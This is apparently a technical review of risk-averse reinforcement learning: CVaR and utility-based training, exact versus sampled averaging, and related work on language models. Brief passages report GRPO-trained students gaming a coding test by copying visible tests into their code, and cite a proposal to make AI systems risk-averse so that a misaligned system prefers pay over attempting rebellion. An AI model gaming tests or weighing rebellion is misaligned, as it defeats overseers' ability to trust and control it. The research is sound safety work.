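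This error is easy to miss when the agent uses a critic. An ordinary critic estimates the average future return, so if the utility function is applied to a reward plus that estimate, the averaging has already removed the differences between possible future returns. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the general point that a nonlinear utility breaks the Bellman equation, which splits a state's value into the next reward and the value of the next state. With CARA utility and no discounting, a critic can avoid this problem. Since e^(−c(r+g)) = e^(−cr) × e^(−cg), it can learn the average of e^(−cg) for the future return g and multiply it by e^(−cr) for the current reward r. For CVaR, according to Luo and Delage, the best policy generally depends on the agent's history, so the agent may have to keep track of the rewards it has collected so far.

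### One trial or a million

Averaging outcomes before applying a utility function is sometimes right. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average power use and delay, while the patient cares about how good that single outcome is likely to be.

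Over a million trials, the fast job with a loss of 500 earns about 1.5 million, give or take 16,000, while the safe job earns exactly 1 million. An owner who can absorb the individual losses is practically certain to do better with the fast job. A CARA agent with c = 0.01 still refuses it, because a CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects them all together. Forethought counts this as an advantage, since an AI can't reason its way out of caution by considering how often it will face the same choice.

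Whether CVaR makes an agent cautious depends on what counts as an outcome. An agent using CVaR at 5% rejects the fast job if each trial is a separate outcome, but accepts it if the outcome is the total of a million trials, because even the worst 5% of totals average about 1.47 million.

### Why the worst outcomes are hard to learn from

The usual way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of trials, keep only the worst few percent and update the policy from those. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the agent runs N trials and keeps a share β, the effective sample size is βN. With 400 trials and a β of 5%, the update uses 20 trials.

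Each of those 20 trials changes the policy in proportion to how far its return falls below the batch's 5% quantile. If the agent takes each job half the time, that quantile is 1, the safe job's reward. Safe trials therefore have no effect, and the policy changes only when the batch includes a disaster, which happens in about 18% of batches.

Even an exact CVaR gradient pushes an agent toward always taking the fast job if the agent starts out taking it more than about 95% of the time. The safe job's reward of 1 is then among the agent's worst 5% of outcomes, and replacing it with the fast job's usual 2 raises the average of those outcomes. Always taking the fast job scores −8, compared with 1 for always taking the safe job.

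*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a related failure called "blindness to success". If many trials tie for the worst return, the trials the method keeps can all have that same return, so the gradient is zero. The method has discarded the better trials. The paper proves that with 25% of trials tied, batches of 400 and a 5% cutoff, the chance of escaping this failure within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million.

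### Making bad conditions more common

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, has two parts. The first starts training on all trials and gradually narrows to the worst few percent over the first 80% of training, so that the agent sees successful strategies early on. The second shifts the simulator toward the conditions that have produced the worst returns and corrects for the shift with importance weights. Usually 20% of each batch still comes from natural conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent learns. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst 5% of trials would cut the gradient's variance by a factor of at least 20.

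They compared CeSoR with an ordinary risk-neutral policy gradient and with standard CVaR training on three simulated tasks.

| Task | Bad event | Risk-neutral agent | Standard CVaR agent | CeSoR agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path charges 32 on average | Took the short path | Failed to learn the long path | Took the long path |
| Driving behind another car | The lead car brakes hard with probability 0.2% at each of 20 decisions | Had rare accidents | Stayed too far back | Kept a safe distance and avoided those accidents |
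| Allocating servers | Demand jumps about once in 72 episodes | Ran 4 servers by default and was slow at peaks | Ran 8 servers all the time | Ran 5 and added more at peaks |

In the maze, the average penalty for passing the guard is 6.4, less than the penalty for the detour, so the risk-neutral agent was right to pass the guard given its goal of the best average result. The standard CVaR agent took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In the driving task, CeSoR lowered the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. The standard CVaR agent did worse on that measure than the risk-neutral agent, even though it was trained to improve it.

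Both parts of CeSoR were necessary in the maze. Without the gradual narrowing, the agent was as blind to success as the standard one, and without the oversampling, it learned the short path. The same problem would arise with the fast job at a loss of 500, because early training on the average would lead the agent to that job and the later CVaR gradient would keep it there.

These results show that changing the goal can produce caution that a correct average would not. However, the dangers weren't extremely rare, since hard braking occurred in about 4% of driving episodes. The experiments limited the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5, which may have left some dangerous conditions with too much weight. The method also needs at least partial control over the training conditions.

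Luo and Delage's remedy doesn't need that control. They add a second training signal based on individual quantiles of the return. A critic can learn these quantiles step by step from every trial, so the good trials are no longer wasted. In their maze, the short path crosses a square whose reward averages −1 with a standard deviation of 30. Standard CVaR training failed there, while the new method quickly settled on the long path across ten runs. In a lunar-landing task where one side of the ground gave a highly variable reward, it was the only method whose agents learned to land on the other side almost every time. Both experiments directly measured learned aversion, but the hazard was a noisy reward on every visit, not a rare disaster.

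### Extrapolating from moderate losses

The curve that Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit to losses above a threshold is a generalized Pareto distribution. In its simplest case, where the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold follow an exponential curve, the average of the worst losses is:

CVaR = u + σ(1 + ln s)

Here u is the threshold, σ is the average excess over it, and s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share that CVaR covers. Suppose 500 of 10,000 losses exceed 10, by 4 on average. To estimate the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, s is 5%/0.1% = 50, and the formula gives 10 + 4 × (1 + ln 50), or about 29.6. This estimate uses 500 losses, whereas a direct average would use only 10. The full formula has an extra parameter for heavier tails. If no threshold fits well, the method uses the direct average instead.

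They tested this on agents that trade a stock to offset the risk of an option, in a simulated market with rare upward jumps. The agents trained to minimize the worst 0.1% of losses, either with or without extreme-value training. On 100,000 ordinary market paths, the two versions had identical average errors. On 3,000 paths chosen for option payoffs in the top 0.1%, extreme-value training lowered the average error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114.27 to 84.36. The advantage persisted with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths.

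An improvement of 7.46 on one path in 1,000 changes the overall average by less than 0.01, so a test of average performance wouldn't detect it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the result doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. During training, the two versions also reached similar validation scores on the worst 0.1%, so the evidence for a better policy comes mainly from the selected paths.

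Extrapolation can fail when the worst cases differ in kind from the moderate ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied grid layouts of which only 0.15% contained many traps. A sample of 96 layouts usually included none of these, and a forecast from such a sample tended to underestimate how bad the worst result would be among 1,920 new layouts. Training the agent to make this forecast more accurate also reduced its largest shortfall relative to the best possible return by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for training to maximize return. Their training sets were large enough to include the rare layouts, though, so this didn't test whether the method works against dangers absent from the training data.

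### Should the estimate change, or the goal?

The two versions of the fast job separate these problems.

| Loss in a disaster | Information available | Agent that maximizes the average | Agent that maximizes CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | True odds | Refuses (−3) | Refuses (−98) |
| 5,000 | 500 tries without a disaster | Accepts (2) | Accepts (2) |
| 500 | True odds | Accepts (1.5) | Refuses (−8) |
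| 500 | 500 tries without a disaster | Accepts (2) | Accepts (2) |

When the loss is 5,000, the safe job already has the better average reward, so an agent that takes the fast job has an estimation or training problem. Giving the agent a risk-averse goal doesn't help if its data contain no disaster, because the worst 5% of its observed rewards are all 2. It can even make the problem worse, because a risk-averse goal depends most on the outcomes the agent sees least often.

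When the loss is 500, a better estimate can't make a risk-neutral agent refuse. The designer should first check whether 500 covers all the harm. If the true loss is above 1,000, correcting the figure is enough, and it leaves the agent's attitude to other risks unchanged. A risk-averse goal is the better fix when the figure is right but the owner can't absorb the loss, or won't run enough trials for the gains to make up for it. The agent then also needs the disaster's true odds.

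## What has been tried with language models?

Researchers have trained language models by averaging over possible next words, and by using answers based on the expected utility of gambles. Averaging over next words can halve the noise, but its effect on the trained models has been mixed. In one study it improved the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model, while in another it made almost no difference at the intended settings. None of these tests involved a rare disaster. Training on gambles makes models much more cautious, even when the stakes are far larger than in training. But the gambles state their odds, so this training doesn't show whether models learn caution better from expected outcomes than from sampled ones.

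### Rewards within a group

For a language model, each token is an action, sampled from the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward. The method subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used eight questions per update and eight answers per question.

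This standardization limits how much one disaster can count. Suppose seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns D less. The eighth reward is then 7D/8 below the group's mean, and the standard deviation is √7 × D/8, so the eighth reward is √7, or about 2.65, standard deviations below the mean, whatever the size of D. No answer in a group of eight can be more standard deviations from the mean. (The limit is 2.47 if the program uses the sample formula for the standard deviation.) If the other seven answers all earn 2, a loss of 5,000 has the same effect as a loss of 5.

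Suppose a language model picks the safe job or the fast job with equal probability, and a simulator plays out each choice. About 99.6% of groups contain no disaster. In those groups the fast job looks better, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies its advantage. If four answers pick the fast job and four pick the safe one, the fast answers score +1 and the safe ones −1. On average, groups without a disaster change θ, which controls the probability of the fast job, by +0.46, while groups with a disaster change it by only about −0.17.

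| Reward for each answer | Average change to θ, loss of 5,000 | Average change to θ, loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled outcome | +0.46 (wrong direction) | +0.46 |
| Expected outcome | −0.46 | +0.46 |

With sampled outcomes, the average update favors the fast job even when it is the wrong choice, and more training reinforces the mistake. At these even odds, the average update would discourage the fast job only if it ended in disaster on more than about a quarter of tries. Subtracting the mean without dividing would preserve the size of the loss, but it would also preserve the noise.

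Using expected outcomes avoids the problem because the job with an expected outcome of −3 scores below the job with an expected outcome of 1 in every group that contains both. Standardizing still removes the size of the difference but keeps its sign. As with reward clipping, the outcomes have to be averaged before this step.

### Averaging over the next token

A model already computes the probability of every possible next token, so it can average over all of them if it can score each one. A natural candidate is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a penalty on this divergence keeps the model close to its original version. If p is the trained model's probability for a token and q is the original's, the divergence for the next token is:

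Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Most training programs estimate the penalty from the sampled token alone. Suppose training has raised the probability of a harmful token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and all other text is equally likely under both models except for a slight decrease to make room. The sampled estimate is −0.01 on 99 visits out of 100 and +4.6 on the other. The exact average is 0.036 on every visit, so it reflects the change even when the model doesn't produce the harmful token.

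Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, applied this average at each position of a sampled text. They proved that the resulting Rao-Blackwellized estimate is unbiased, never negative and no noisier than the usual one. They tested it on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive movie reviews, drawing 4,000 texts for each of 512 prompts. With one text per estimate, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, roughly halving the variance. With ten texts, the standard deviation fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

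A popular alternative adds a correction meant to stabilize the estimate, but it did much worse, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The correction is based on the ratio q/p, which becomes enormous for texts that the original model favored but the trained model seldom writes, so it can make the estimate more vulnerable to rare samples. Numerical errors also lowered the average from 6.76 to 6.28.

Amini and colleagues then used the exact average during training. Across five runs, the models' rewards and divergence varied less than with the ordinary estimate. They also trained 18 models with each estimator, varying the strength of the penalty, and identified the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. Models trained with the exact average made up 76% of these, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5.

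These gains come from a better estimate of the penalty. The reward for the finished text still comes from samples, and each average depends on earlier tokens that were also sampled. If the harm appears only after hundreds of tokens, averaging over a single token leaves most of the randomness.

### A penalty for the weakest step

Zimmer and colleagues applied the same idea to distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. GRPO rewards only correct final answers, so a student can learn to reach them through faulty reasoning. A common remedy is to penalize the student's disagreement with the teacher across the whole answer, but many easy steps can then offset one very implausible step.

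Zimmer and colleagues limit the average disagreement cost up to every point in an answer, instead of penalizing the total. Suppose one answer has a cost of 1 at each of two steps, and another has costs of 2 and 0. A penalty on the total would be the same for both, but with a limit of 1 on the average, the second answer fails at its first step. In training, the penalty for breaking the limit was 20, and the reward for a correct final answer was 1.

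A violation happens at a particular token, so one pass through the teacher shows which next tokens would cause one. The gradient then splits into two parts:

∇J = E[Σₜ ∇ Σₐ π(a|sₜ) R(sₜ, a)] + E[Σₜ Gₜ₊₁ ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The first part averages the immediate reward R exactly over every possible next token a. The second uses G, the return from the rest of the sampled answer. If tokens that would break the limit have a total probability of 1%, the average includes their expected penalty of 0.2 on every visit, whereas the sampled version includes a penalty of 20 on one visit in 100. As in the wrong-button example, the agent's own choice causes the disaster, and the policy gives the probability of that choice.

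The table compares GRPO with the method at its best-performing limit. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. The last column shows how often answers stayed within a fixed limit on disagreement with the teacher.

| Student and test | Method | Correct final answer | Correct with valid reasoning | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | GRPO | 34.8% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
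| | Worst-case limit | 34.9% | 30.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | GRPO | 18.8% | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| | Worst-case limit | 20.5% | 14.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Symbolic | GRPO | 76.2% | 64.4% | 1.0% |
| | Worst-case limit | 76.1% | 65.8% | 83.9% |

The gains in valid reasoning are small, but the method keeps students much closer to the teacher without reducing their accuracy. In a programming test, GRPO students learned to copy the visible tests into their code. They passed 92% of problems, but only 1.8% of their solutions also had valid reasoning, compared with 34.2% for the new method.

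Zimmer and colleagues proved that exact averaging can't increase the variance of the immediate-reward part. They did not measure the variance, and they did not test their method without the averaging, so the results may come entirely from the new limit. Students almost always obeyed the limit during training, but much less often on new questions.

### Less noise, almost the same result

*REAL Loss* (Tian, 2026) compared training with and without the averaging, but the aim was to speed up speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together. The small model is trained to get as many tokens accepted as possible before the first rejection.

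For a three-token draft, the sampled estimate of this number is b₁ + b₁b₂ + b₁b₂b₃, where each b is the acceptance weight for one sampled token. Tian's Rao-Blackwellized version replaces the last b in each term with its average over the vocabulary, a, giving a₁ + b₁a₂ + b₁b₂a₃. The earlier factors stay sampled because the tokens accepted so far determine what can come next.

Some earlier methods wrongly replace every factor with its average. Tian gives a two-token example in which this reverses the gradient, from +0.20 to −0.12. Averaging ignores which first tokens pass the check, so it gives too much weight to continuations that the small model will rarely reach.

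Averaging only the last factor lowered the gradient variance by 52% to 58%. The reduction was 76% to 84% for the second token's term, but only 27% to 38% for the seventh's, which contains more sampled factors. At the settings for which Tian designed the method, the lower variance made almost no difference to the final result. After three passes through the training data, the large model advanced by an average of 4.792 tokens per check with averaging and 4.791 without it. Averaging helped early in training, and it gave slightly better results when the models chose tokens less randomly.

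All three methods compute the sum exactly over the full vocabulary, which often contains 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, but approximate by sampling the surrounding text. Zimmer and colleagues' method also requires the student and teacher to divide text into the same tokens.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

A harmful output can be too rare to appear in testing and still occur often once many people use a model. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a failure on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts from users would produce about 100 failures.

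Wu and Hilton (2025) compared two ways of estimating how often a fixed model produces a rare output. One was importance sampling, and the other extrapolated from a distribution fitted to the model's raw token scores. Jones and others instead forecast the risk on the worst prompts a model will meet. They score each test prompt by how close the model comes to failure, fit a line relating the highest scores to their rarity, and extend that line to much rarer prompts.

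The risk score can measure an expected outcome. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's tests, it was −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of this therefore scores higher than one with a 1 in a million chance, even if neither produces an offensive response during testing. The forecast was still too low for all 11 models they tested on toxic user prompts, because the worst prompts didn't follow the line used for the forecast.

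To fix this, they trained the model so that the forecast became accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large set that stood in for later use, then trained the model to reduce the error in the forecast from the small set to the large one. To stop the model from matching the forecast by becoming riskier, they ignored changes that would raise a prompt's risk score.

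In the main language-model test, a game, the model had to keep a password secret. Forecast training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training that directly lowered the risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount, but forecast training changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts far less. These results show that models can learn from the probability of a failure without one occurring, but not how much better that is than training on sampled responses.

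Other work trains on the worst results instead of estimating how often they occur. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts CVaR to human-feedback training and reports higher average rewards on the least favorable prompts than the other methods tested. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method fixes the level of caution during training, and proposes a single model whose caution users can adjust afterward. Improving the average reward on difficult prompts doesn't establish that a method prevents harmful responses that almost never occur, because those are much harder to observe than a low average reward.

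### Learning caution from stated odds

The clearest evidence that training can change how models choose between risks comes from gambles with known probabilities. The motivation is a proposal by Forethought to make AI systems risk-averse about money and other resources, so that a system with the wrong goals might accept modest pay for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. For example, a CARA agent with c = 0.01 would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling everything. But an agent that was too risk-averse might steal $10 if it was almost certain to succeed.

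*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on ones with astronomically high stakes. The correct answer was the option with the highest expected CARA utility. The training-set sizes below come from Dhoot and colleagues, who reused three of the methods.

| Method | How it works | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
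|---|---|---|
| No extra training | — | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates 1,000 worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but 300 of the questions have options tied for best | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from 600 pairs to prefer the risk-averse answer to the one with the highest average payoff | 52% |
| Activation steering | The researchers shift the model's internal activity toward caution | 39% |

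The effect carried over across 98 orders of magnitude and appeared in smaller, larger and different models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard, since even the best models took the risky option about 30% of the time. The conference abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat different rates (65%, 67% and 46% for the three training methods) and reports that activation steering worked poorly on Qwen.

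The higher stakes simplify the choice. With c = 0.01, utility is almost flat above $1,000, so a prize of $10,000 is worth nearly as much as any larger prize. When both options offer huge prizes or nothing, the model only has to choose the one more likely to pay. Large losses also simplify the choice. One test question offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and either option loses $70,000 otherwise. The first option is right because it has the smaller chance of that loss.

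Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach caution as a character trait. They wrote 12 descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave each one to a frozen copy of the model. They trained a second copy, without the description, to match the first copy's word probabilities. The training prompts were 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or responding to an incident, and none were menus of gambles with numerical odds.

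The experiments covered two Qwen models and two Gemma models. On the standard questions, character training was competitive with the methods that had trained on that format. It had a large advantage on the Qwen models when the questions changed form, for example when the model had to act through a software tool or the odds were given in words. On these questions, the best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. On Gemma, the other methods did as well or better.

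The larger Gemma model was also too cautious every time on gambles close to the point of indifference, and all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. A high rate of safe choices therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned the right amount of caution.

### The missing sampled-payoff test

In the gamble-based training methods that Zhang and Dhoot describe, the target answer is calculated from the stated odds. Character training uses a written description with instructions for the model to make the same kind of calculation. The studies show that models can learn from such targets. None of the methods trains the model on the result of a gamble that was played out, so the studies have no comparison group trained on sampled payoffs.

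That difference could be large even without a rare disaster. For example, an agent might choose between the same even chance of $100 or nothing and a sure $40. With c = 0.01, the sure amount's utility is only about 0.014 higher than the gamble's average utility, while the utility of a single play has a standard deviation of 0.316. A learner would need about 540 plays to reduce the standard error to the size of that gap, but comparing the expected utilities gives the correct choice immediately.

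The fast job with a loss of 500 would be a harder test. An agent trained on expected utility would learn to refuse it. A sampled disaster has a utility of about −145, but standardizing within a group of eight would cut its effect to 2.65 standard deviations. The average update would still push the agent toward the fast job, so standardization would cancel the caution the utility function was supposed to add.

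A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same choices, some with rewards from sampled utilities and others with rewards from average utilities. The prompts should not state the odds, because a model that can calculate the answer doesn't need to learn it from the rewards. Ge and colleagues also found that models can choose differently when they see past payoffs instead of stated odds. The test should include disasters with a 1 in 1,000 chance, since the sample questions that Dhoot and colleagues print use no probability below 1%. It should also run with and without group standardization, to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the limit on large losses.

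## What does averaging cost in computation?

An exact average takes roughly one calculation per possible outcome, which is usually little computation for a rare, severe disaster. The fast job has only two outcomes, while ordinary sampling needs about 25,000 tries to estimate its value with a standard error of 1. Averaging takes much more computation when an update has to cover thousands of outcomes or several motors at once, although many of these cases have shortcuts. Finding and checking the probabilities is often more work than the averaging itself.

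### Exact and sampled updates on the same budget

Sutton and Barto compare the two kinds of update given equal computation. Most of the computation in an update is looking up the values of possible next states. With a branching factor of b, an exact update looks up b values and a sampled update looks up one, so an exact update takes about as much computation as b sampled ones.

Their analysis assumes that the b next states are equally likely, that their values are already correct, and that the current estimate is off by 1. The exact update removes the whole error, but only once it is complete. After t sampled updates, the typical remaining error is:

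√((b − 1) / (bt))

One hundred samples reduce the error to about 0.1, using a tenth of the computation of an exact update when there are 1,000 next states and a hundredth when there are 10,000. The learner can use the computation it saves to update other states, whose improved values make later updates more accurate. Sutton and Barto conclude that sampling is probably better when the branching factor is large and there are too many states to solve the problem exactly. With only two next states, the exact update is better, because two samples still leave an error of 0.5.

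### When one outcome is rare and extreme

The error formula follows if the next states' values are independent draws with a variance of 1. The variance of one sample is then, on average, 1 − Σp², where each p is the probability of one next state. With b equally likely next states, this is (b − 1)/b.

Unequal probabilities would strengthen the case for sampling, under the same assumption about values. Sutton and Barto leave this as an exercise. If one of 1,000 outcomes has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, the variance falls from 0.999 to 0.19, so about a fifth as many samples give the same accuracy.

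But that assumes an outcome's value is unrelated to its probability. In the fast job, the rare outcome is 5,000 worse than the common one, and the variance is 24,975. An initial estimate of 0 for the job's value is off by 3. A sampled average needs about 2,800 tries before its typical error falls below 3, whereas an exact update removes the error with two evaluations.

### A break-even formula

Let p be the disaster's probability, L the difference between the disaster and the normal outcome, and s the standard error we want. Sampling needs p(1 − p)L²/s² tries, so an exact average over b outcomes is cheaper when:

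b < p(1 − p)L² / s²

This assumes that evaluating an outcome takes as much computation as sampling one. If the normal outcomes also vary, sampling takes more tries and the break-even point rises.

| Probability of disaster | Loss | Standard error wanted | Outcomes at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 1 | 225 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | About 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 2 | About 6,200 |
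| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.25 | About 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 1 | About 25 million |

A standard error of 2 is half the gap between the two jobs when the loss is 5,000, and 0.25 is half the gap when the loss is 500. The average loss is 5 in every row except the one with a loss of 500. If the average loss stays the same, making the disaster ten times rarer means sampling takes about ten times as much computation, while the exact average takes the same amount as before.

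Weighted simulation reduces the number of samples needed. If a simulator produces the disaster half the time, the variance falls to 49, and the break-even point for a standard error of 1 drops from about 25,000 outcomes to about 50. An exact sum over 1,000 outcomes would then take about 20 times as much computation as sampling.

Handling the disaster separately from the other outcomes takes little computation, even when there are many of them. Suppose a job has 10,000 possible outcomes: one disaster and 9,999 others whose values have a standard deviation of 1. Trying the disaster once and sampling one of the others, then weighting the two results by their probabilities, gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.

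The formula covers a single decision. A 20-step task with two outcomes per step has about a million possible paths, but a table of state values reduces the work to 40 evaluations, as long as the rest of the task depends only on which step the agent has reached.

### Updating one outcome at a time

An exact average doesn't have to be recalculated from scratch whenever one value changes. Van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, propose this update:

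V(s) ← V(s) + γ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − U(s′)]

P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and U(s′) is the value of s′ currently included in the average. The update replaces U(s′) in the average with the new value of s′, which the program then stores as U(s′). If the estimated value of the disaster falls by 1,000, one update lowers the fast job's value by 1 without using the value of any other outcome.

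The time per update therefore doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. Storing the old values takes extra memory, which grows in the same way as the memory for the model. In tests on a ring of ten states, one small update per step performed about as well as ordinary temporal-difference learning with its best step size, and it had no step size to tune.

Small updates also let the program choose which outcomes to process first. Sutton and Barto warn that full exact updates can waste computation on unlikely transitions. *Prioritized sweeping* reduces this waste by processing the most important changes first, for example by ranking each outcome by its probability times its change in value. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance whose value has changed by 5,000 scores 5, so it comes before an outcome with a 1 in 2 chance whose value has changed by 1, which scores 0.5. But van Seijen and Sutton estimate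 the probabilities by counting past outcomes, so a disaster that has never happened gets no update.

### Costs by method

| Method | Main work | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over a few actions | One value per action | In proportion to the number of actions |
| Exact formula for a bell-curve policy | A small matrix, with 36 entries for a robot with six motors | With the square of the number of motors |
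| Extra actions through a critic | One value per sampled action (up to 512 in the tests by Petit and colleagues) | In proportion to the number of samples |
| Extra actions through a learned model | Several simulated steps per action | With the number of samples and steps |
| Evenly spaced grid of actions | At ten settings per motor, 10 points for one motor and 1 million for six | Exponentially with the number of motors |
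| Gaussian process, as in ALOQ | Inverting a matrix that covers all past trials | With the cube of the number of trials |
| Sum over a vocabulary | 50,000 to 150,000 scores per token | With vocabulary size and text length |
| Adapted sampling distribution | Weighting each sample and adjusting or training the sampler | With the number of samples and the complexity of the sampler |

Ciosek and Whiteson say the lower variance of their bell-curve formula comes "essentially for free" because the policy already has to store a matrix the same size as the one the formula needs.

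Extra computation can go toward sampling another action in every state or collecting data from more states. Nauman and Cygan prove that in one-step problems such as the two jobs, an extra action never reduces the variance more than a fresh trial if both take the same computation. If an extra action takes only 1% as much, then by their formula a second action reduces the variance more, unless the noise between states is more than about 50 times the noise from the agent's choices. Even at 1%, adding actions beyond about 100 never reduces the variance more than using the same computation for fresh trials. These limits account only for variance, not for errors in the critic.

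In longer tasks, sampling an extra action in a state can help even when it takes as much computation as sampling another state, because one choice affects many later rewards. Nauman and Cygan compared 1,024 states with two actions each against 2,048 states with one action each in six simulated control tasks. The agents with two actions had the higher top score in four tasks, but did much worse in a reaching task (428 against 776).

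A Gaussian process suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation and a few hundred trials are enough. The matrix inversion it requires takes about 125,000 times as much work with 10,000 trials as with 200. The amount of computation also depends on the algorithm. Paul and colleagues could not run the older method by Williams, Santner and Notz beyond 100 trials on one of their rare-event test functions because it took too much computation.

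Adapting a sampling distribution can take almost no computation or a great deal. The algorithm by Frank and colleagues needs only two running averages per state. A learned proposal requires training another network, but for very rare language-model outputs, the method by Yang and colleagues saved far more computation than that training used.

### Memory for a whole vocabulary

The sum over a language model's vocabulary needs no extra runs of the model, so the main difficulty is memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000, 64 answers of 512 tokens each produce about 4.9 billion scores, which take about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. Comparing with a second model doubles that. A sampled estimate needs only 32,768 scores from each model.

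According to *OPRD* (2026), a paper on distillation, this memory use makes the full sum infeasible for long texts with modern vocabularies. But *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that gets an exact result without most of the storage. It processes the vocabulary in blocks and keeps only running totals.

The full sum can be worth the extra memory. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared it with sampled tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model scored 84.1 and 60.0 when trained with the full sum, and 82.1 and 57.3 when trained with sampled tokens, but the full sum used more memory at its peak.

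A common compromise is to include only the most likely tokens. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the top 16 tokens covered most of the probability and took 144 mebibytes per batch. This compromise works poorly when the dangerous token is rare, because, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it discards the probability of every token outside the chosen group. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) instead combines all the remaining tokens into a single "tail" term, which adds almost no memory.

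Even with a tail term, a KL divergence computed from the top tokens can understate a rare danger. When the harmful token's probability rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the full KL divergence was 0.036. Suppose that token isn't in the top 16, which have a total probability of about 96% under the original model. Using only the top 16, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, gives a KL divergence of zero. Including the tail term gives only 0.001, because it combines the harmful token's increase with the probability of many harmless tokens.

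Measured training times suggest that computing the sum adds little time. Zimmer and colleagues report that their method took less than 23 hours on a single accelerator, compared with about 16 hours for GRPO. But GRPO doesn't use a teacher model, and the other methods that do took about as long as theirs, so the extra hours don't measure the time added by averaging.

### Computation, real trials and real disasters

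A method that uses more computation may still be much cheaper overall if it avoids real accidents. This table shows what it takes to estimate the fast job's value with a standard error of 1.

| Method | Evaluations or simulated tries | Real tries | Real disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average with known odds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted simulation with disasters half the time | About 50 | 0 | 0 |
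| Ordinary simulation | About 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning on real jobs | 0 | About 25,000 | About 25 |

If a simulated try takes one second, ordinary simulation takes about seven hours and weighted simulation takes less than a minute. That difference may not matter for one estimate, but it would for an agent that needs thousands. On real jobs, the 25 disasters cost 125,000 regardless of the computer's speed.

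Before each trial, the variant of ALOQ that mixes simulated and physical trials estimates how much each kind would reduce its uncertainty about the policy's real performance. It chooses the simulation if the ratio of the simulated trial's reduction to the physical trial's is above a threshold, which the designer sets according to their relative costs. In the ball-hitting experiment, each run was limited to 200 trials in total, and the best policies needed fewer than 50 physical ones. Performance in simulated tests was stable across a wide range of thresholds.

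A physical trial doesn't always need a real disaster. Paul and colleagues point out that a trainer can imitate a broken joint by disabling its motor. Such a trial shows how the robot performs with a broken joint, but not how often joints break.

### Building and checking the outcome model

Computing an exact average requires the probability of each outcome, while sampling requires only a simulator that produces outcomes at the right rates. Sutton and Barto note that such a simulator is generally much easier to obtain than the probabilities. A driving simulator, for example, can produce crashes even if nobody has calculated how likely they are.

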